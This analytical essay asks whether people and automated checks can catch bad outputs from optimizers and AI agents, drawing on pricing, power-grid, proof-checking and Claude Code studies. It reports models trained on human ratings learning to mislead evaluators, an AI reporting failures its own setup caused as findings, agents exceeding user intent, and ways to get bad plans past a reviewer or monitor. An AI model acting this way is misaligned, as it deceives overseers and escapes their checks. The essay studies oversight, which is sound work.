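The method depends on an optimizer that comes close to the best plan every time. In the workshop, an extra hour of painting appeared to add $40 to a profit of $3,800, or about 1 percent. If the profit from an AI service's plans varied by 2 percent from one run to the next, the manager would need many runs to detect a difference that small. The reviewer also has to think of a limit before she can test how much it affects profit.

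Where there is a choice, the hospital would do better to have the AI write the optimization model and let ordinary software produce the roster. This is practical for a roster but not for every task, since nobody can write down rules that translate a novel well. The rules for a roster might fill a page, and the head nurse is more likely to notice that seniority is missing from a page of rules than from 180 shift assignments, though she still has to know that it belongs there.

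## Whether a reviewer can recognise a bad solution

A head nurse who is given a finished roster without any rules can still compare it with what she knows about her ward. How much this helps depends on the fault. Almost anyone would reject an absurd plan on sight, such as a menu with 500 gallons of vinegar. A plausible plan, such as Stanford's vaccine list or a roster with only junior nurses at night, can do just as much harm but looks like something a competent person might have produced.

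### Which faults get fixed

With better optimizers, reviewers might see few absurd plans but still regularly see bad ones that look plausible. This depends on which improves, the search or the specification.

When a constraint is missing, a stronger search often produces a more extreme plan, which is at least easier to reject. Dantzig's program found the vinegar among 500 foods because it reliably found the best score, whereas a weaker search might have settled on stew and potatoes.

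A richer specification removes absurd plans, because each new limit rules out the plans that break it. But people mostly add a limit after they notice a fault, and they notice absurd faults first. Suppose a new roster service has 80 absurd faults and 20 plausible ones. In each round of use, the hospital notices and fixes 90 percent of the remaining absurd faults and 10 percent of the remaining plausible ones.

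| | Absurd faults | Plausible faults | Share the hospital will notice next |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80 | 20 | 74% |
| After one round | 8 | 18 | 35% |
| After two rounds | 0.8 | 16.2 | 14% |

The service's faults have fallen from 100 to 17, and the hospital overlooks about 15 in the third round, compared with 26 in the first. But review now catches only one fault in seven. Although these numbers are invented, the share caught will fall whenever people find and fix one kind of fault faster than the other.

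A service built on a language model probably starts some way down this table, because the model has already learned much of the common knowledge that rules out absurd plans. Early AI agents still made many obvious mistakes. When the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, appeared in October 2025, Scale AI analysed hundreds of failed submissions to it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects. Of the failed submissions, 35.7 percent were incomplete or malformed, with truncated videos, missing files or empty folders. Another common problem, in 45.6 percent of failures, was work below a professional standard, which can take more skill to spot than an empty folder.

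Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, tried a much newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, before its release in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he found that it was still much worse than people at parts of many tasks, but that these gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or invented facts. This is one user's impression, but it is what we would expect from the table.

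### When a rejected plan comes back

Soares doubted that people could evaluate a plan for changing the world at all. Even a reviewer who is nearly always right can miss a bad solution if an optimizer gets many attempts.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 95 percent of bad plans and passes 5 percent. If each bad plan arrives once and disappears when she rejects it, 5 in 100 get through. Now suppose a process with only bad plans keeps proposing new ones until she passes one. The chance that she has passed one by the nth attempt is

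1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Bad plans proposed | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 60 | 95% |

The formula assumes that each bad plan has the same 5 percent chance of passing, whatever happened to the others. Real reviews can depart from this in either direction. If every roster's only fault is that it ignores seniority, the head nurse will pass the first one if she never thinks about seniority and reject all 60 if she always checks it. Repeated rejections might also make her suspicious or tired. A process that uses her rejections to work out what she overlooks will need fewer attempts to get a bad roster past her than the formula predicts.

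Repetition does less harm when good plans are common. Suppose nine in ten proposals are good, and the reviewer passes 90 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad. Only about 0.6 percent of the plans she approves are bad, whether or not the process tries again after a rejection. But if a missing constraint makes 99 in 100 proposals bad, about 85 percent of the plans she approves are bad, even though she is just as good at telling good plans from bad. We can therefore infer little from her approval unless we have some idea of how often the process proposes good plans.

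A service might generate 100 rosters and show the reviewer only the one it predicts she will rate highest. Suppose the true quality of the rosters follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and her ratings add an independent error with the same standard deviation. On average, the roster she would rate highest gets 3.5 points more than a typical one but is only 1.8 points better.

Choosing by rating still helped, since the winner is much better than average, but it helps less as the ratings get noisier. If her errors vary three times as much as quality does, the winner's rating is 7.9 points above average, while its quality is only 0.8 points above. Most of the top-rated rosters' lead then comes from her errors.

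### Advice scored on its results

This kind of selection matters most if something in an AI service pushes it toward winning approval. Drexler considered the problem for "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, which some people had suggested would be safer than agents. An oracle's advice affects the world once clients act on it, so if developers optimize an oracle for the results of its advice, the optimization rewards it for getting clients to accept that advice. At a minimum, he expected such an oracle to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks.

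Drexler's solution is to score advice by the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose an AI adviser proposes insulating a house. Let p be the chance that the owner agrees and V the amount she would save if she did. An adviser optimized for actual results maximizes pV, while Drexler's maximizes V alone.

| Description of the job | Chance she agrees | Saving if she does | Score for results | Score for results if followed |
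|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 |
| Exaggerated | 90% | $1,000 | $900 | $1,000 |

Exaggeration raises the first score but not the second, because V does not depend on how likely the owner is to agree. The argument seems right, though it shows only that the adviser has no incentive to exaggerate. An accurate description and an exaggerated one score the same, so developers would still have to reward accuracy separately.

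They would also need to measure V carefully. V has to be what the job would save this owner, and the average saving among past clients who agreed could be a poor guide to that. If an alarming description put off everyone except the owners of drafty old houses, the average would rise even though the job was no better.

Drexler also suggests that the oracle offer several options, because people's preferences are hard to reduce to a single score. The options should be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect without being worse in another. The client can then weigh cost against risk herself.

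Drexler acknowledges that none of this deals with missing constraints. An option can still meet the stated objective in a perverse way, and preventing that depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. The objective in Dantzig's program did not depend on whether he drank the vinegar.

Drexler also warns that companies may not build oracles this way. If developers compete and measure success by demand, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. He thinks competition already favors systems that strongly manipulate people's choices, and will often continue to unless something counters it. He shows that developers can avoid optimizing for approval, but gives little reason to expect that they will when approval increases sales.

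### Training on human ratings

A further objection is that developers already use human approval to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The raters see an answer but usually not what would happen if someone acted on it, so their ratings can't supply the V in Drexler's score.

Drexler describes AI development as a chain of stages, each optimized for its own measure of performance. If one stage uses ratings, the finished service may have learned to produce what raters like, even if its only task is to find good rosters.

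In an early experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions and write programs, and had people evaluate the results. They concluded that the models had learned from an imperfect training reward to exploit the evaluators' weaknesses and to persuade them even when the answers were wrong.

They then tested a perfect reward, which a model earned for an answer only if it was correct, and for a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its explanations were generally unconvincing and led evaluators to answer that they were unsure.

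The comparison supports Drexler's view that a better score can remove much of the pressure to mislead. It also shows how hard such a score is to get, because this one required an answer key, and people who have an answer key don't need a reviewer. Review can also lose correct answers, when reviewers reject them because the explanations are poor. The models that Wen and colleagues used are long out of date, so their experiment is better evidence that training can lead models to mislead reviewers than of how large that effect is now.

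It also bears on Drexler's proposal to use predictions of human approval to screen plans. A service that drops any plan people would probably object to is fairly safe, because predicted approval only has to reach a threshold and the service chooses among the remaining plans by how well they do the task. A service that looks for the plan with the highest predicted approval will tend to choose one whose approval was overestimated, as in the example of the 100 rosters.

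Optimizers can also exploit automatic scoring, as the agents building Google's operating system appeared to do in an early run. That was a favorable case for review because the people who noticed could discard the run and start again.

### Experts reading research proposals

Research proposals are a hard test of review because nobody can look up the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research as well as people can. They first had to find out how well people agree with each other.

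Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers were assigned to each question. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

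Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others had more mundane causes, such as one person misreading a proposal.

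For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60 percent of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

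The 77 percent is a generous measure of human reviewers, because Baig and colleagues chose clear pairs, and a reviewer at work can't set aside the unclear cases. On the other hand, one reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The researchers were also judging promise, on which sensible people differ. They might agree much more often about whether a ward needs a senior nurse at night.

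The models' errors matter for Drexler's plan to have a second AI system criticize each proposal. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When both proposals answered the same question, 42 percent of the models' justifications suggested that directness had driven the choice, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Removing the research question improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

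A service that had to satisfy such a critic could gain by restating the question in every proposal. Developers can correct for a bias they know about, for instance by showing the critic both orders or hiding the question, but the service could still exploit the remaining biases.

The evaluation group METR has found similar gaps. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review's account of their work, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check the answers,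 but it is harder to apply where success is less well defined. Optimizers may therefore be improving faster at producing plans than AI critics are at judging them.

### Work that looks finished

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on 11 tasks from its own everyday work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the standards they apply to human employees. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of these standards on average.

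Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe one obvious fault and one that was much harder to spot. The obvious one appeared when Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style. It produced a chart so crammed with information that it failed to communicate, which an editor would send back in seconds.

The hidden fault was in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models. Astra limited how much text each model could produce, and the limit was so low that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

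A reader who saw only the conclusions could easily have believed them. Suppose one of the tested models would normally answer 70 percent of the questions correctly. If 22 percent of its runs are cut off at random, it scores about 55 percent, which looks plausible. The fault is obvious only to someone who looks at the unanswered runs and checks why they stopped.

Epoch's staff did find it, which counts in favor of expert review. They knew the work from doing it themselves, and they had written down what a good result needed before grading. Few reviewers of routine output have either advantage. A grader who sticks closely to a written list of requirements may also pass a fault that the list doesn't cover.

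Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two were nearly tied on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so a hospital that used the same model to write and criticize a roster might learn less than it expected.

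Bad solutions are easier to recognise when the task is small. A person can check a basic chart against its data in a minute or two. Epoch dropped making a basic chart from its original set of tasks because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, software can take over most of the reviewer's work. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The proof has to be written in a formal language, including the obvious steps that people normally skip, so until recently mathematicians needed years to translate a long proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that people no longer need to write the code for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, because AI can generate it.

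The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what human review of a hard proof involves. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a serious proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians, one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it.

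In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, following a simplified version of Wiles's argument. The proof has 13 million lines and includes about 29,500 intermediate theorems. It is too long for anyone to review by reading, but nobody has to, because Lean checked every step.

If referees passed 5 percent of bad proofs, about 31 of the 621 would have gotten through. A sound checker passes none, so the only risk from repeated submissions is wasted computing time, even if the optimizer is opaque or optimizes for approval. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalize the theorem at Imperial College London, expects these methods to reduce referees' work and to allow rigorous checks of mathematics written by AI.

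But the checker has to be sound, and people have to use it properly. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a tiny bogus proof that Lean displayed as checked. The security firm had found a bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. When a program tried to read one character at an impossibly distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that the same text was both empty and not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

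The firm built this proof on purpose and reported the bug, and Lean's developers finished fixing it within five days. An optimizer rewarded only when Lean accepts its proofs could have exploited the same bug without reporting it.

A careful reviewer would have caught the trick without reading the argument, because Lean can list the axioms, or basic assumptions, that a proof depends on. The bogus proof had an extra axiom, which amounted to trusting the compiled code. Claude's proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for unproved steps, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

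People also have to judge whether Lean checked the statement they care about. If someone left the word "positive" out of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and a sound checker would never accept a proof of it. But if someone wrongly added the condition that c is smaller than a, the statement would be true and trivial, because cⁿ would be smaller than aⁿ and so couldn't equal aⁿ + bⁿ. Lean would accept a one-line proof and show the same checkmark as for the real theorem.

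Anthropic guarded against this by using another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. That works well for a famous theorem that takes one line to state. Most practical work has no trusted statement to compare with, so a person has to write one.

In software, a missing constraint is an error in the statement to be proved. Suppose a programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of patients by age, and asks for a proof that the output is always in order of age. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would verify the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same patients as the input.

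The furniture workshop's first plan came with an equally good proof. Carpentry was limited by x + 3y ≤ 90 and painting by x + y ≤ 50. Multiplying the first limit by 20 and the second by 40, then adding them, gives 60x + 100y ≤ 3,800. The left side is the workshop's profit, so no plan within the two limits can earn more than $3,800. The first plan, for 30 tables and 20 cabinets, earns that amount. The proof is correct and anyone can check it in a minute, but the plan needs ten more spaces than the drying racks have.

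## Whether people can keep up with volume and speed

A foreman who receives one production plan a week has time to notice that it would overfill the drying racks. Many optimizers in commercial use produce far more output than that, and the companies that run them have had to decide how much of it people should review.

### Prices at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando has to set discounts for about 900,000 articles in 25 countries (Gouttes, 2024, *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans*). Its optimizer sets new discounts every week, and a person who spent one second on each article would need 250 hours to review them all once.

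The optimizer described in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) uses a forecasting model to predict weekly demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts. An integer program then picks a discount between zero and 70 percent for each product to maximize profit while meeting a revenue target. It must also stay within hard limits, such as a maximum discount and a maximum price change from one week to the next. Many products sell rarely, so some forecasts are very uncertain, and the limits prevent a bad forecast from causing a drastic price change.

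After the optimizer sets prices, category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override a price with a lower one, which then applies in every country. A pricing manager for each country approves or rejects these overrides in batches that can hold thousands of products. They check only whether the overall level of discount suits the country's targets, so nobody examines individual prices at this stage. During the study, overrides accounted for about 7 percent of daily prices and about 15 percent of revenue.

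The other 93 percent of the optimizer's prices took effect unchanged. Managers may have checked many of these and agreed with them, or may never have looked. An average product category contains about 39,000 products, so spending even one second on each would take almost 11 hours.

Huelden and colleagues tested the overrides by blocking some of them without telling the category managers. The smaller of their two experiments covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries for 15 days. It included only overrides that software ranked in the worse half by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the optimizer's. The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked every override.

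| Effect on overridden products | Smaller experiment, worse half only | Larger experiment, all overrides | Larger experiment, better half | Larger experiment, worse half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −50% | −27% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −51% | −21% |
| Profit | +237% | −13% (not significant) | −32% | +11% (not significant) |

Blocking the overrides that the software predicted would do badly greatly raised profit in the smaller experiment. The percentage increase was so large partly because these products earned little, and with the overrides in force, one half of them lost money on average. Blocking all overrides cut revenue on the affected products and had no significant effect on profit. Across the whole product range, where most products had no override to block, revenue and profit did not change significantly.

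The managers evidently had useful knowledge that the optimizer lacked, since blocking their better overrides cost Zalando money. Huelden and colleagues think the hard limits explain part of this. A limit that stops the optimizer from acting on a bad forecast also stops it from making a large price cut that would have been profitable. A manager who knows that a style has gone out of fashion can exceed the limit. The software's prediction can then confirm that the cut makes sense, so the managers and the software check each other's decisions.

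### Car parts and clearance sales

Buyers at an American car parts retailer overrode their software much more often. The software flagged slow-selling products for stores to stop stocking, and the buyers rejected more than half of its choices, as George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* reports. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a 12-month experiment with the retailer, covering more than 30,000 products. Some stores followed the buyers' overrides, while other, randomly selected stores ignored them. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent.

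For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profitability by more than 23 percent. A new part has no sales history for the software to use. Dealerships handle repairs while a car is under warranty and order parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn early which parts are failing. The buyers learned this by talking to the manufacturers. On older parts, which were most of the retailer's parts, the buyers' overrides did harm.

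Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied a pricing tool at the Spanish fashion chain Zara. During clearance sales, the tool recommended a weekly price for each category of similar garments, and the manager for each country made the final decision. A 2008 pilot had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 percent. In the winter of 2010, managers had hundreds of prices to set each week. They followed 61 percent of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46 percent where franchisees owned them. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged.

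A heavier workload affected the two groups differently. With each additional category in a product group, managers in own-store countries became 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the tool, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, although the evidence for the franchises is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the own-store managers returned to an old rule of thumb of clearing the stock and merging categories to leave fewer prices to set. The franchise managers seem to have left more of the work to the tool. Neither group seems to have responded by examining each recommendation more closely.

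Zara then showed the managers the revenue measure that the tool was maximizing, which had no clear effect. A year later, Zara added each manager's own result for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers followed the tool about 9.5 percentage points more often. The revenue measure was presumably hard for them to interpret without a comparison.

### What profit leaves out

These studies measured profit, revenue or how often people agreed with the software, but none measured how often people catch an absurd output. None of them planted an absurd price to test whether a manager would stop it, and at Zalando the hard limits had probably removed most such prices before a manager could see them.

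Judging overrides by profit can even make a good one look bad, because a measure based on the objective doesn't include the value of adding a constraint the objective lacks. The pharmacy owner who keeps bottled water at $2 before a hurricane earns $367.50 less that day than she would at the most profitable price. In an experiment like Zalando's, blocking her decision would look like an improvement.

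Short experiments also reveal little about rare faults. Suppose a manager's ordinary overrides cost her company $1,000 a week, but once in two years she stops a fault that would have cost $200,000. Over the two years, her ordinary overrides cost $104,000, and she saves the company almost twice that. A two-week experiment has only about a 2 percent chance of including the fault, so the company would probably block her overrides based on the results.

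Overrides can also cause problems later. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and three co-authors, points out that overrides change the sales data from which pricing software learns. If a manager always marks down raincoats, the software gets no data on how they sell at full price.

### A new dispatch every five minutes

Electricity markets are a closer test of whether people catch absurd outputs. Every five minutes, an optimizer in eastern Australia sets the electricity price and calculates how much each power station should generate to keep the grid within its physical limits at the lowest cost. In 2004, faulty inputs caused four episodes of wild prices. In one, a false reading sent the price in Victoria to $9,501 per megawatt-hour, when the average for the year was about $30.

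*Proposed Code Change to Introduce Revision of Dispatch Pricing* (2005), by the market operator NEMMCO, divided review between software and staff. NEMMCO thought software could not reliably tell a wrong price from an unusual but correct one, but control room staff normally could. The software would flag a run when prices and flows between regions changed abruptly, and staff would then have 30 minutes to look for a faulty input. If they found none in time, the price would stand. Based on the results for 2004, NEMMCO expected fewer than eight false alarms a year.

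By 2020 the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had taken over from NEMMCO. Its *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021) counts 376 flagged runs in 2020, about one a day. AEMO staff accepted the prices every time, and the later analysis found no faulty input in any of these runs. Many were flagged because power companies changed their bids, and others because prices fell below zero.

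The staff were right all 376 times, but anyone who accepted every price without looking would have had the same record. Because none of the prices that year were wrong, we can't calculate how often the staff would catch a wrong one. Hundreds of false alarms in a row may also make it harder to take the next one seriously.

The flags missed a real fault on August 10, 2022. At 11:30 that morning, AEMO installed an update meant only to make the optimizer run more reliably. According to AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine* (2022), a bug in the update replaced some figures in the constraints with default values. One constraint sets how much backup the grid needs in case part of an aluminum smelter suddenly stops drawing power. It includes a figure that is normally close to zero, multiplied by four. The default value was 1,100, so the constraint required an extra 4,400 megawatts of backup.

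The optimizer dispatched almost five times the normal amount of some kinds of backup, and their prices rose to the legal maximum of $15,500. About 1,000 megawatts of generation had to stay off the grid. The automatic flags used electricity prices and flows between regions, but not backup prices. NEMMCO had considered including backup prices in its original scheme but decided against it, at least at first.

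AEMO's staff saw that constraints were failing but couldn't tell why. AEMO had classified the update as having no effect on the optimizer's results, so it had not announced it widely to staff. They took about 40 minutes to trace the failures to the update, while the optimizer kept running every five minutes. By the time they reversed it, 13 runs had gone wrong. AEMO corrected all the prices by the end of the next day, but power stations had already followed the faulty instructions, and some of their owners could claim compensation.

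In this case people quickly recognized an absurd result but couldn't stop it from taking effect. Anne Dantzig could serve an ordinary supper while her husband looked for the mistake in his model, but a power grid needs new instructions every five minutes, so someone has to prepare a safe fallback in advance. AEMO has since replaced the default values with reasonable worst-case ones.

A less noticeable fault can last much longer. In Western Australia, AEMO (2024) determined that 992 runs had used clearly incorrect data on small-scale solar power. It then gave its control room new tools that made the data easier to see.

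### Warnings and hard limits

A hard limit can stop a fault before anyone has worked out its cause. In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, the order set off 711 alerts. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, and the rest were warnings, which the trader clicked through.

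According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm that began selling it in portions, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The desk had no hard limit on the total value of an order, although the equivalent desk in New York did. Such a limit would have stopped the whole order, whereas the warnings relied on the attention of the person who had just made the mistake.

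A hard limit can cap how large a value gets or how fast it changes. The biologist Eisen (2011) illustrates the difference in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used simple automatic rules to price new copies of an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and bordeebook then raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both prices therefore rose by about 27 percent a day, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone at either company stepped in.

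After the correction, bordeebook's price was $134.97. Rising 27 percent a day, it would take about 51 days to reach $23.7 million again, so the sellers had plenty of time to notice. A ceiling of $1,000 would have stopped the rise on the ninth day. A limit of 10 percent a week on price changes would have let the price keep rising, but it would have taken about five months to reach $1,000, giving the sellers longer to spot the problem. Neither limit would have blocked a price of $500, even though used copies cost as little as $35.54.

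### Approval fatigue

AI agents may ask a person to approve each action, which also creates a problem of volume. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after approving many requests in a row. Users accepted 93 percent of the requests, and 97 percent in a later count.

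Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a more direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

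The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, which uses an AI model to approve or block commands, stopped 937 of them, or 89 percent. Early in a session the testers stopped about 17 percent, but after 50 or more requests they stopped about 5 percent. Auto mode did equally well throughout.

This comes close to directly measuring how often people catch an output they plainly should reject, which nobody seems to have measured for operations research. The testers did very poorly, and adding them to the automated check would hardly have helped. The software alone would have stopped 937 dangerous commands, and requiring approval from both the software and the tester would have stopped 943. The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through, compared with about 16 if they had done as well on these as they did overall.

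The 13.6 percent figure may not apply widely, though. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of their own, and someone with a company's customer database open might be much more careful. Each tester also saw only one planted command. The drop over a session may partly reflect who got that far, since people who had already dealt with 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an announcement that it was making auto mode the default.

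Some evidence from ordinary use supports this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. However, users weren't randomly assigned to the modes, so the work may have differed, and an AI model graded the harm.

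According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission requests in Claude Code, either entirely or for a kind of command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started with all requests off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often get no review.

The automated check is less reliable when a command is less clearly wrong. In an earlier test on 52 real commands that had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified the command as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves.

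The check avoids a weakness of human reviewers because Claude's explanations can't influence its decisions. Its input includes the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not those explanations. Including the explanations and the results of earlier commands made the check worse at spotting commands that went too far. After three blocked commands in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which limits how many times an agent can try to get a command past the check.

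### Reviewing plans instead of commands

Claude Code can also show a user its plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. This might mean that people review more carefully when they face fewer, larger decisions, as Drexler hoped they would at a project's natural stopping points.

It might also mean only that a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a plan has 16 steps, and a user has the same 3 percent chance of objecting to each, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is

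1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39 percent

Users could therefore reject 39 percent of plans without checking any step more closely than they check a single command. They may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans were bad or how many bad plans users approved. A much better test would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people notice it.

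Larger decisions can also make individual items harder to check. When one of Zalando's pricing managers approves a batch of overrides, the manager can tell almost nothing about a single product from the overall discount. In a batch of 5,000 products, one coat at 70 percent off instead of 20 percent raises the average discount by a hundredth of a percentage point.

An approved plan also leaves details open. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. Claude tried to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to delete old branches would have looked sensible. Having a person judge the plan and software check each command against it seems reasonable, but this will work only as well as the plan describes what the person wants.

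### Targets in the Iran war

In war, reviewers may have little time, and nobody can reverse a mistake. Newsweek (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on each target, since planners may have approved some in advance and many people can work at the same time. If 50 teams had split the targets, for example, each would have had more than an hour per target.

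One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, 2026. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision. He did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

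The suggested causes have different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, a reviewer relying on the same file could have studied it for a week and seen nothing wrong. She would have needed a recent image of the site or a rule against using old information. If people ignored a warning, then review found the problem and the people in charge failed to act, as the chief residents said had happened at Stanford. Only over-reliance on AI would be a failure of attention like approval fatigue. Knowing that a person made the final decision doesn't help to distinguish these causes, because the testers in Anthropic's study made the final decision too.

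### Work that software can take over

Hard limits can replace human monitoring for any fault that someone can describe beforehand as a number or a simple rule, such as an order above a certain value or a night shift without a senior nurse. They work at any speed, without the lapses in concentration that affect people. An automated check like auto mode can cover dangers too varied for one rule, such as sending confidential files to a public website. In Anthropic's results, the automated check did much better than a person facing a long stream of requests.

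Limits and automated checks are both much weaker against a fault that looks ordinary. A ceiling of $10 on bottled water would not stop a price of $5.50 before a hurricane. To catch it, an automated check would need information about the storm and the owner's view of raising prices in an emergency. A limit can also be wrong. In the Australian power market, the bug was in the constraints, so the optimizer produced absurd results by following them.

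People can look for ordinary-looking faults by checking a random sample if the faults are common enough. If one in 100 of Zalando's 900,000 articles has a bad price, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a manager who spent two minutes on each article would finish in ten hours. Sampling suits missing constraints fairly well, because the same omission often affects many outputs. But the sample would have only one chance in 3,000 of including a single disastrous price, so the company would still need hard limits to prevent one. The manager also has to recognize a bad price, and two minutes may not be enough for that.

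## Whether trial runs predict behaviour in use

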